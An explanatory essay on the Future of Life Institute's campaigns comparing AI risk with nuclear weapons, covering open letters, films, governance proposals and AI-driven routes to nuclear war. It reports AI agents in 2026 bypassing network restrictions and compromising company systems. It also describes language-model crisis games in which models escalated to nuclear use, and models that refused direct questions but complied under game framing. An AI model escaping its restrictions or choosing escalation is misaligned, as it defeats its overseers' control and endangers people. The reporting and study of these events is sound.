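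The Future of Life Institute's least popular letter shows how much wording can matter. The *Open Letter Against Reckless Nuclear Escalation and Use*, which the institute wrote in 2022 about the war in Ukraine, has 998 signatures, about a quarter as many as the 2017 nuclear letter. It first demanded that everyone condemn nuclear first use and nuclear threats, which many people could accept. But it also asked them to condemn "misleading atrocity propaganda", attacks such as the one on the Nord Stream pipelines, and attempts to portray critics of escalation as disloyal. Someone who feared nuclear war but had different views on Ukraine could easily have refused to sign. The 2017 letter and the 2025 statement each made one main demand, which people could support for their own reasons.

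### The Future of Life Award

Since 2017 FLI has given an award to people who helped to protect humanity and received little recognition for it at the time. The first two awards, of $50,000 each, went posthumously to the Soviet officers Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. FLI then honoured people who had worked on banning biological weapons, eradicating smallpox and protecting the ozone layer, before returning to nuclear weapons. In 2022 it chose eight people who had helped to discover and publicise nuclear winter, and in 2023 it chose the makers of two nuclear films from 1983, *The Day After* and *WarGames*. The 2024 award went to three pioneers of computer ethics and AI safety.

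FLI uses the award to tell stories that are harder to tell in a report or petition. The stories of Arkhipov and Petrov make a statistical risk easy to imagine and suggest that one person's judgement can matter. The other winners support the argument that international prohibitions can work, since governments banned biological weapons and phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

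The award can also simplify what happened, because the record of close calls shows that Petrov was one of several safeguards, and a prize for one man makes the others easy to forget. The 2022 winners included Carl Sagan, Alan Robock and Brian Toon, all on one side of the scientific dispute about nuclear winter. FLI was entitled to honour their work, but an award does not make their estimates more reliable. There is no sign that the award has changed any government's policy, though it would be unfair to expect that of a prize.

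### Films

The two films FLI honoured had more visible effects than most open letters. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen, and the resulting inquiry led to a presidential directive on computer security in 1984.

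This is unusually good evidence of influence, since it includes a named official, a question and a resulting directive. But the directive dealt with hacking, not the number of missiles. The effect of *The Day After* is harder to determine, because Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years before he saw it.

FLI borrowed the method for AI. In *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, attackers use palm-sized drones with facial recognition to kill politicians and students. Campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva on autonomous weapons. FLI released sequels in 2021 and 2025 and also made *Artificial Escalation*, about AI in nuclear command. By the end of 2025 governments had still not agreed on a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

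Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, objected that the plot of *Slaughterbots* depends on terrorists getting such drones in large numbers and nobody finding a defence against them. This difficulty is common in campaign films, which can show what a disaster would look like but not how likely it is. Viewers may assume a disaster is likely because the film makes it vivid.

Superintelligence poses an additional problem for campaigners because audiences have watched fictional machines turn on people for decades. One of the London marchers, quoted by Yeni Şafak, felt he had to apologise for sounding "very science fiction". The makers of *The Day After* did not have to persuade anyone that nuclear weapons existed. This may be partly why FLI has also made quieter films. It produced one series with The Elders, a group of former presidents and other leaders that Nelson Mandela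 founded. In the series, members of the group discuss policy with experts from different generations. Their description of the series lists Russell as the AI expert.

### The demand for prohibition

FLI's campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons both seem to have drawn on earlier bans on chemical and biological weapons. In FLI's letter asking for a ban on autonomous weapons, researchers pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported those bans, and FLI made the same comparison in its 2017 nuclear letter. Researchers signed the autonomous weapons letter two years before the nuclear treaty negotiations, so the dates do not support the idea that FLI learned to ask for bans from that treaty and then applied the approach to AI.

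The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a milder demand in 2023. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

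The closest nuclear precedent for an AI pause is the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the early 1980s, rather than the ban treaty. Its supporters wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons, without first giving up the ones they had. The Reagan administration replied that a freeze would preserve Soviet advantages. According to Dawn, critics of FLI in Silicon Valley and the White House now say that slowing down would help China. Both objections are weaker if both sides stop and each can check on the other. Such checks were much easier to arrange for missile silos than they would be for AI training runs.

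In 2025 FLI replaced its call for a pause with a call for a prohibition on superintelligence that could be lifted with scientific agreement and public support. The nuclear ban has no such conditions. A conditional ban is easier to defend to people who hope AI will cure diseases, but it is harder to apply, because someone has to decide when scientists agree and how much public support is enough.

The nuclear campaign relied on stigma, which could hurt AI companies more directly than it hurts missile makers. AI companies sell to the public and compete for a fairly small number of researchers who can work elsewhere. But hundreds of millions of people find their products useful, and many of them would not see a chatbot as a step towards superintelligence.

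Some smaller countries also have more leverage over AI than over nuclear weapons. The states that joined the nuclear ban control nothing that the nuclear powers need for their arsenals, but the most advanced AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. A few countries without leading AI companies of their own could therefore do a lot to enforce a prohibition, if they wanted one and could withstand pressure from the United States and China.

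### What the letters achieved

The table sets FLI's five main texts beside the events that followed them. The last column does not imply that a letter caused anything.

| Text | Demand | Signatories | Addressee | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear letter, 2017 | Support for a UN ban on nuclear weapons | 3,789 people with a scientific background | The signatories' own governments | 122 states adopted the treaty; no nuclear-armed state has joined |
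| AI pause letter, 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 | All AI labs, then governments | No leading lab announced such a pause |
| Letter with The Elders, 2024 | Long-term leadership on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI | 2,672 | World leaders and candidates for office | A pandemic agreement and a UN scientific panel on AI; no successor to New START |
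| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | More than 134,000 | Nobody named | No international prohibition |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | More than 30 principles, including the same prohibition | 908 prominent people and 313 organisations, and more than a million people through public campaigns | Policymakers and company executives | A voluntary accord between the White House and six companies; no international prohibition |

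The 2017 letter has the most successful outcome in the table, but governments had decided to negotiate before FLI wrote it. The pause letter failed to get a pause, and Musk predicted when he signed it that the leading developers would ignore it, but it drew far more attention than the nuclear letter. In the following months, the heads of several AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and Senate leaders invited FLI to give its views on regulation. Some of this would have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

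The letter also drew criticism from Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of one of the papers it cited, who said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege" that some people do not have. She and her colleagues objected that FLI was drawing attention away from people AI was already hurting. The 2026 declaration may partly reflect such criticism, since it covers children's safety, jobs and privacy as well as superintelligence.

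The 2024 letter is the only one that gives nuclear weapons and AI equal standing. The Elders (2024) and FLI released it on 15 February, just before the Munich Security Conference. *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity* (Duncan, 2024) reports that more than 130 people had signed it by then. *AI could pose 'grave danger' to the world, warns open letter* (Nunwick, 2024) reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer's grandson was among them.

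The Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership* asks governments to finance clean energy, restart arms control talks, conclude a pandemic treaty and begin building global rules for AI. These requests are specific enough to compare with later events. Governments adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, leaving an important annex for later, and the UN created a scientific panel on AI, but diplomats were already working on both before the letter appeared. The letter might have made the most difference on arms control, because no negotiation was under way, but nothing came of that request.

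The figure of more than a million for the 2026 declaration is a poor measure of support for a prohibition if it includes signatures from petitions with weaker demands. The 908 people and 313 organisations on the page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) were invited to endorse the full text. Members of the public could sign through campaign sites such as Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose organisers promise to deliver it to policymakers and executives. A related petition, Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), also has a button labelled "Sign The Declaration", but the pledge beside it is much weaker. It calls for AI that serves humanity and for companies to be accountable, and does not mention superintelligence.

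FLI also cites a poll of 1,004 likely American voters in which 80% chose "humans in charge" with strong oversight and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Few people would oppose keeping humans in charge, so the question probably exaggerates the difference. The finding that 69% want superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe is more relevant, though it is weak evidence of how many would base their vote on the issue.

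A few months later, some AI companies also began to call for a slower pace. Yeni Şafak reports that in July 2026 AI agents bypassed network restrictions in an internal test and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

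This resembles what FLI asked for in 2023, but the companies had more immediate reasons. OpenAI paused after failures in its own systems, for as long as it chose, whereas the 2023 signatories wanted all labs to stop together. FLI may have made it easier for Amodei to raise the subject, since a call to slow down was no longer new. We cannot tell how much difference that made without evidence from the people who made these decisions.

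The political response fell well short of FLI's demands. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The declaration had called for independent bodies with the power to prohibit a system, "not industry self-regulation".

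The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has had its clearest results from ordinary lobbying on narrower questions. It argued that the European Union's AI Act should cover general-purpose systems, and the final law does, although others wanted this too. According to an FLI press release, Florida's governor told state agencies in March 2026 to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The governor named FLI as a partner, so the project can be attributed to it with some confidence, though it has very little to do with human extinction.

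### From one sentence to an atomic agency

Besides borrowing methods, AI campaigners cite nuclear weapons in their arguments. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023. Its signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

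This compares how seriously people should take the two dangers. It does not imply that the dangers work in similar ways or need similar rules, any more than it implies that AI resembles a virus. The argument for taking rules from nuclear policy needs further steps:

1. AI could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war.
2. No country can protect itself from that harm by controlling only its own developers.
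3. Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear technology and managed it partly through international institutions.
4. They should therefore build similar institutions for AI.

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence eight days before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on AI risk. They thought the world would eventually need one. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Countries declare what they have, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. If the figures do not match, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force the country to comply.

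An AI agency on these lines would need something to count in place of uranium, and the most common suggestion is the advanced chips used to train large models. Inspectors might check where the chips are and how much computing power each developer uses, and they could require safety tests above some threshold.

Campaigners also compare AI with nuclear power stations. In its petition, Ekō points out that nuclear plants have shutdown procedures and argues that AI systems should have an off-switch. Most governments that permit nuclear power license and inspect reactors, whereas supporters of the ban treaty want to eliminate nuclear weapons. Someone who says AI is "like nuclear" may therefore be arguing for either regulation or prohibition.

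### What researchers take from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works to examine how scholars use the analogy. She searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, then checked the reference lists of those she selected. Each work had to focus mainly on AI risk or governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear field. She excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth or made no recommendation about AI.

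She sorted the works into four areas, the first of which covers the early years of a technology and the first attempts to control it. In the late 1930s the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret, and a study by Katja Grace found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers' main ideas would leak, so they should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep them far ahead of rivals.

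This group also includes work on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance. One reviewed study warns that rivals will reject any AI proposal that seems to lock in one country's lead. Others describe it as somewhat encouraging that governments seriously discussed such a radical plan.

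The second area is international security. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted mutually assured destruction into what they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage discourages any country from racing to build a superintelligence alone. Another group combined models of nuclear arms races and patent competition, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because a developer that feels safer may release a less mature system sooner. Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals, and found that sharing complex technology required more trust because explaining it could reveal secrets.

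International institutions and agreements are the third area, and writers most often cite the IAEA as a model. Most who discuss it also explain why nobody could simply copy it. Some prefer to combine features of several bodies, including those for aviation and climate science. Mauricio Baker is more optimistic about inspections. He studied how countries verified nuclear arms agreements and argued that verifying AI agreements might pose no worse problems than those countries had already managed, provided that inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance.

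The fourth area is domestic safety regulation, where researchers look mainly at nuclear power and industries such as aviation. They suggest requiring developers to show that a system's risks are below a set limit before using it. They also recommend insurance and liability rules for very large accidents, and compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses.

Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers precise terms for discussing rivalry between states. Researchers can also learn from it which policies failed, or succeeded only because of something special about nuclear technology. For example, if the IAEA can do its job because uranium is physical and detectable, then an AI agency would also need something physical to inspect. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once considered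 equally ambitious ones.

### How far this answers the critics

Critics of the comparison usually point out that AI has many ordinary uses, that private companies lead its development, that software is hard to detect and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Mallory Stewart, the US State Department's assistant secretary for arms control under President Biden, adds in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* that nuclear weapons are "not an evolving risk" in the way AI is, because what they can fundamentally do does not change. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) accepts that both technologies could cause irreversible harm, but doubts that treaties can keep up with models that anyone can copy once they are public.

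Hatz has a reasonable answer to the point about ordinary uses. The scholars she reviewed mostly agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, and those who propose arms control tend to focus on particular military capabilities. That answer applies less well to superintelligence, which might be developed from the same general-purpose systems that people use at work.

The work on domestic regulation partly addresses the point about private companies. In the United States, private companies run most nuclear power stations, and a public regulator can refuse them a licence. But reactor designs change slowly, and the regulator can usually learn what it needs about a design before anyone builds it. An AI regulator would have to assess systems whose abilities sometimes surprise their developers.

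Counting chips is a promising way to detect AI training runs, but only large ones. According to one of the studies in the review, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and a developer can release a trained model for anyone to copy, which has no direct nuclear equivalent. If developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips, inspections will catch fewer of them. The comparison therefore supports starting inspections early, while training the most powerful systems still takes enormous data centres.

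Hatz required each work to draw on nuclear history and make a recommendation about AI, so she mostly selected authors who had found the comparison useful. She can show that they used it in several ways, but not that they reached better conclusions than they would have by studying aviation, medicine or the internet. Treating both similarities and differences as lessons is also risky, because the comparison then seems useful whatever the facts are. A stricter test would be whether nuclear history has led anyone to a proposal for AI that worked and that they would otherwise have missed, but it is too early to tell.

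Her defence is more useful to researchers than to campaigners, because researchers can learn from the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A campaigner who mentions nuclear war to show that AI is dangerous needs the two to be alike in at least that respect. The comparison can also encourage people who want to build superintelligence first, since they may see the history of the bomb as a success. Angry Planet reports that the US Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that America would win.

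Disagreement about the risk is the hardest problem for anyone who wants to copy nuclear institutions. After August 1945 nobody had to be persuaded that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, while experts still disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. The incidents of 2026 may have narrowed that disagreement a little by showing that AI agents can escape their restrictions, but they did not show that AI can end humanity. Even general agreement might not be enough. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew what the bomb could do when the Baruch Plan failed, yet they did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 22 years later.

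## The argument that AI makes nuclear war more likely

Campaigners argue that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. If they are right, an AI organisation has a reason to work on nuclear policy whichever of the two risks is larger.

The strength of this reason for campaigning on both depends on how much AI raises the risk of nuclear war. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war were 1% and AI raised it to 1.1%, the chance of a war over 75 years would rise from about 53% to about 56%. Nobody has a good estimate of the real increase, so the argument depends on how plausible the individual routes to war are. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), a policy brief for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), describes most of the routes that campaigners now cite.

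| Route | What AI contributes | What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | A warning or recommendation in a crisis | The advice is wrong and people under pressure accept it | Retaliation for an attack that is not happening |
| Less time | Faster analysis and faster weapons | Each side speeds up to keep pace with the other, and nobody has time to check or talk | Escalation that neither government wanted |
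| Better sensing | Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles | A government fears that it could lose its weapons in a first strike | Earlier use in a crisis, or a larger arsenal |
| Attacks on command systems | More capable hacking tools and autonomous weapons | A government loses contact with its forces or thinks it is about to | A launch while it still can, or one that nobody authorised |

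Chaudhry and Klein also worried about AI-generated disinformation, such as a fake video in which a leader seems to order a strike. This is another way for bad information to reach people who have only minutes to check it.

### Trusting a false alarm

An AI system that looks for signs of a nuclear attack has very little real data to learn from. Countries have records of missile tests, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so developers would have to rely heavily on simulations. The system might fail in a real crisis that differed from the simulations, and officers might be unable to tell how it reached its conclusion.

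Even a very accurate warning system would raise mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack being under way at any check is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when there is no attack. In 10 million checks, it would detect about 99 of 100 real attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts would be real. An officer who has heard that the system catches 99% of attacks could easily think an alert is 99% certain to be real.

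A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If it is also equally accurate, it will confirm about 98 of the 99 detected attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. An alert from both sensors would then be real about 91% of the time. If the second sensor showed nothing, the chance of a real attack would fall to about 1 in 10,000. Stanislav Petrov had this kind of evidence in 1983, when ground radars showed no missiles.

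The benefit mostly disappears if the sensors share a weakness. Suppose half of the false alarms came from something that triggered both sensors, such as a fault in the AI software that processes their data. A double alert would then be real only about 2% of the time. Militaries want AI partly to combine data from many sensors into one assessment, so they need to ensure officers can still see what each sensor detected.

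The risk also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, a single alert from the same system would be real about half the time. Leaders would have more reason to believe an alert, so a false one would be more likely to start a war.

A human can in principle catch the machine's error, but Chaudhry and Klein doubt that this would work, because people tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. The evidence for this bias comes from other fields. Petrov did overrule his computers, but one officer's decision is weak evidence of what others would do. The way a warning is displayed can also influence people. Jon Wolfsthal, then director of the global risk programme at the Federation of American Scientists, compared a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile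 launch preparation detected", both of which could describe the same satellite image.

### Less time to decide

If AI software finishes in one minute an analysis that used to take six, a president could have five more minutes to think, but only if nobody uses that time for something else. FLI has pointed out that when only one side is faster, it gains time to make good decisions, but when both sides try to be faster, neither gains an advantage and both may leave more to machines.

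Chaudhry and Klein call the worst version "artificial escalation". One country's AI system detects military movements and recommends a response. The other country's system treats that response as a threat and recommends a stronger response. Commanders on each side assume that the enemy is acting at machine speed and feel that they cannot wait. A participant in one expert discussion argued for slowness, saying that delays in diplomacy and other human channels give governments a chance to calm down.

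AI can also shorten the time available for a decision by making weapons harder to track. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the example of hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around defences, and claims that they could cut this time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That may overstate the loss of warning, since infrared satellites should still detect the rocket that launches the weapon. The defender would mainly lose time for radar confirmation, which makes a false alarm easier to recognise.

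### Finding hidden missiles

Russia and China move some of their missiles around on land to protect them from a first strike, while the United States, Britain and France rely heavily on submarines. AI could help an enemy find mobile launchers in satellite images, or combine sonar data with models of the ocean to track submarines. A government that expected to lose its weapons would be under pressure to use them early.

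A successful disarming strike would be extremely difficult even with very good sensors. If an attacker had a 95% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 mobile missiles, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. At 99% per missile, the chance would still be only about 37%. The attacker would also have to trust software that it had never used against a real nuclear force.

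Fear of such a strike could be dangerous long before the strike became possible. The defender doesn't know how well the other side's sensors work and may assume the worst. Some experts think China is expanding its arsenal partly because it worries its forces might not survive, though other motives are possible. Chinese submarines are noisier than American ones, so better detection at sea would probably threaten them first.

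The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a related danger in "left of launch" operations, in which a military tries to stop missiles before they leave the ground. The United States is adding AI to the systems it uses to predict launches. A predicted launch gives leaders a reason to strike first, and if they do, they may never find out whether the prediction was right.

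AI could plausibly make nuclear war more likely by exposing hidden weapons, but the timing is very hard to predict. A breakthrough in quantum sensors might do more than AI to expose them, and the owners of missiles and submarines can use AI to hide them better.

### Attacks on command systems

Hackers can use AI to find flaws in software and write messages that trick officials into giving them access. They might also corrupt the data that a military uses to train its AI, so that the system ignores some threats or reports ones that do not exist. A hacker who only wanted to spy on a command system could still cause a crisis if the defender mistook the intrusion for the start of an attack.

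Physical attacks could have the same effect. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons, following targeting plans made with AI, might hit sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. The risk is greater where a country uses the same satellites or command posts for nuclear and conventional operations, because an enemy trying to win a conventional battle could damage its nuclear command system.

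The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes the threat of autonomous hacking harder to dismiss. But Hugging Face's systems were connected to the internet, whereas governments isolate at least some of their nuclear systems from outside networks. Defenders are also using AI. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that the Pentagon is making progress in using AI to protect nuclear command systems from cyberattacks.

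### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have studied how AI might behave in a nuclear crisis by having language models play games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21.

On every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, with 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline. On each turn, there was a small chance that an accident would replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

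The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in most of their games but rarely reached a full strategic exchange.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is one case and 14% is two. Gemini chose strategic war deliberately, but in both of GPT-5.2's cases the game's accident rule turned an already extreme choice into an all-out attack.

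GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the games. Payne gives the same figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. Both figures could be correct, because a game would count towards the first even if only one side used a weapon.

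These results are weak evidence about what governments would do. No government has given a language model the powers that the models had in the game, and a real president would have advisers, allies and a population at risk. The game was a contest with a winner and no real consequences. Payne also had no human players for comparison, though he cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

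A model's answer can depend on how researchers present the task. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of nine models refused when researchers asked them directly about launching a nuclear attack, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Only one of the two countries in that game had nuclear weapons, and it would win by using them, so a decision to launch might show only that the model understood the rules.

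The games are more useful as a test of models that a military might use for advice. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a model can seem cautious in one kind of test and act very differently under time pressure, although Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Before using such a model to advise commanders, a military would therefore need to test it under deadlines, with false information and in losing positions.

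### FLI's film and proposals

FLI first presented this danger to a wide audience in *Artificial Escalation*, a short film released in July 2023. The film dramatises the loop in which AI systems on opposing sides react to each other.

That month, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a research review, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), but did not adopt its policy options as FLI positions. Some options concerned AI directly, such as a ban on automated retaliation and a rule that leaders should never decide to launch based on a single source of information. Others were older arms-control ideas, including taking missiles off high alert.

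That November, Chaudhry and Klein made FLI's own recommendations to the United States government. They wanted meaningful human control at each step of a nuclear decision, and a law requiring it for any use of lethal force, because a conventional war could turn nuclear. They also recommended better hotlines, strict testing of military AI before purchase, and a promise never to start a nuclear war. That promise would be useful with or without AI, since it might make an ambiguous warning seem less threatening, but American allies that depend on the threat of nuclear first use would object strongly.

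From 2022 to 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) helped fund talks among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, ran the talks, which ended with a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The talks led to the *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), in which FLI and Strategic Foresight Group proposed rules for the five countries.

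Under the framework, governments would use AI only to support human decisions. They would physically separate launch controls from early-warning and advisory systems, so that a faulty warning could not trigger a launch by itself. If AI helped detect threats, officers would need another source of information to check its findings against. The five governments would promise not to launch cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command systems or corrupt the data those systems use. They would also audit their own systems, publish their nuclear doctrines and set up a way to communicate quickly if an AI system malfunctioned.

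The framework is in some ways more modest than the 2023 brief, since it does not call for a no-first-use pledge. The two organisations admit that an agreement would be hard, because openness about algorithms may be "utopian" and inspectors cannot see software as they can see missiles. Their ban on cyberattacks would be especially hard to enforce, because governments rarely admit to them and may not know who carried one out.

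### What the roundtables found

The Federation of American Scientists has examined the same problem at two meetings in Washington. FLI paid for both, and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote a background paper for the first, so the resulting reports are not fully independent support for FLI's position. But the participants included people from government, the military and nuclear policy, and they did not simply condemn the use of AI.

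According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the United States already used older, rule-based AI to combine early-warning data. It was unclear whether the country was considering generative AI, such as chatbots, for nuclear command systems. The roughly 30 participants at the first meeting, in February 2025, saw little danger in using AI to predict when equipment will need repairs. They worried much more about targeting, war planning and advice to leaders, where there is less real data and a mistake could do more harm.

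The participants knew of no agreed American method for judging whether a proposed use of AI was safe, or whether another change could achieve the same thing with less risk. For example, a president who wanted more time to decide could change the policy on launching quickly instead of buying faster software. The participants also saw an opportunity for officials to set limits before new equipment arrived, because much of the American system was too old to run modern AI.

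More than 60 people attended the second meeting, in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports no overall verdict on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous. Participants preferred to judge each use separately, by what the system did and what control people kept over it. The resulting policy options include a warning about "function creep", in which a tool that a military buys for a harmless purpose gradually takes on a more dangerous one. For example, a program that sorts satellite images might later suggest which missile sites to attack.

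The 2026 participants also said that AI developers often know little about nuclear operations, while policymakers often don't know what current models can and cannot do. Organisations such as FLI can help by bringing the two groups together, which is a better reason for an AI organisation to take part than a general claim that both technologies are dangerous.

### How AI could reduce the danger

Austin Long, a nuclear-policy specialist at MIT, thinks AI could improve early warning. American systems for processing infrared and radar data are already highly automated, and AI could compare their results with records of earlier launches. Long expects any added risk of false alarms to be modest compared with the existing risk. In the illustrative example above, a system that cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise the chance that an alert was real from about 1% to about 9%, though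 most alerts would still be false.

AI could also reduce the risk by making communications more reliable. If an attack damaged some links, AI might find another route for messages between leaders and their forces. A president who trusted the system to keep working could wait longer before retaliating. FLI's 2023 review cites an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, which also found that AI was most likely to be stabilising in communications. The same assessment found that most other uses in nuclear command would have uncertain or destabilising effects.

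AI might also help governments verify arms control agreements by sorting through more satellite images than human analysts could examine. This would be especially valuable now that American and Russian inspections under New START have ended. But software that can count mobile missiles for a treaty may also help locate them for an attack. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on when and where to count, as they have with human inspectors.

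### Whether leaders would give up the decision

A commentary in AI Frontiers disputes the popular fear of machines starting a nuclear war. It argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. Elected leaders would face public outrage if they tried, and authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals found none for using AI in nuclear decisions.

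Militaries also need AI less in nuclear war than in conventional war. AI helped the United States find and track the more than 10,000 targets it struck in the first four weeks of its 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear forces mostly have large targets that planners chose in advance. Scharre and Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work.

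The Soviet Union is the main exception to the claim that leaders will always keep control. It built a semi-automated system called Perimetr, or "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. Long writes that once someone had activated it and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. By other accounts, it passed the authority to a lower-ranking officer, so a human may still have made the final decision. The Soviet leaders did not trust their generals enough to delegate the decision in advance, and a ruler who shares that distrust might find AI attractive.

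A leader might also want an automated system because it makes threats more believable. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz presented more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public with a scenario in which Russia attacked Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Some participants read that people controlled the decision to strike, while others read that Russia had handed it to an automated system. Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, a Bulgarian report on the study, says that members of the public who read about the automated threat were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons. The members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support backing down. These effects are moderate and come from an imagined crisis, but they show why a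 government might build such a system or pretend to have one.

None of the four routes requires a leader to hand over the decision to AI. A president can make every choice personally and still rely on a false warning. The AI Frontiers commentary largely accepts this, saying that AI makes nuclear war more likely through arms races, misperception and faster weapons. It disagrees with campaigners mainly about priorities, and recommends limits on hypersonic missiles over promises about machines, which it regards as symbolic.

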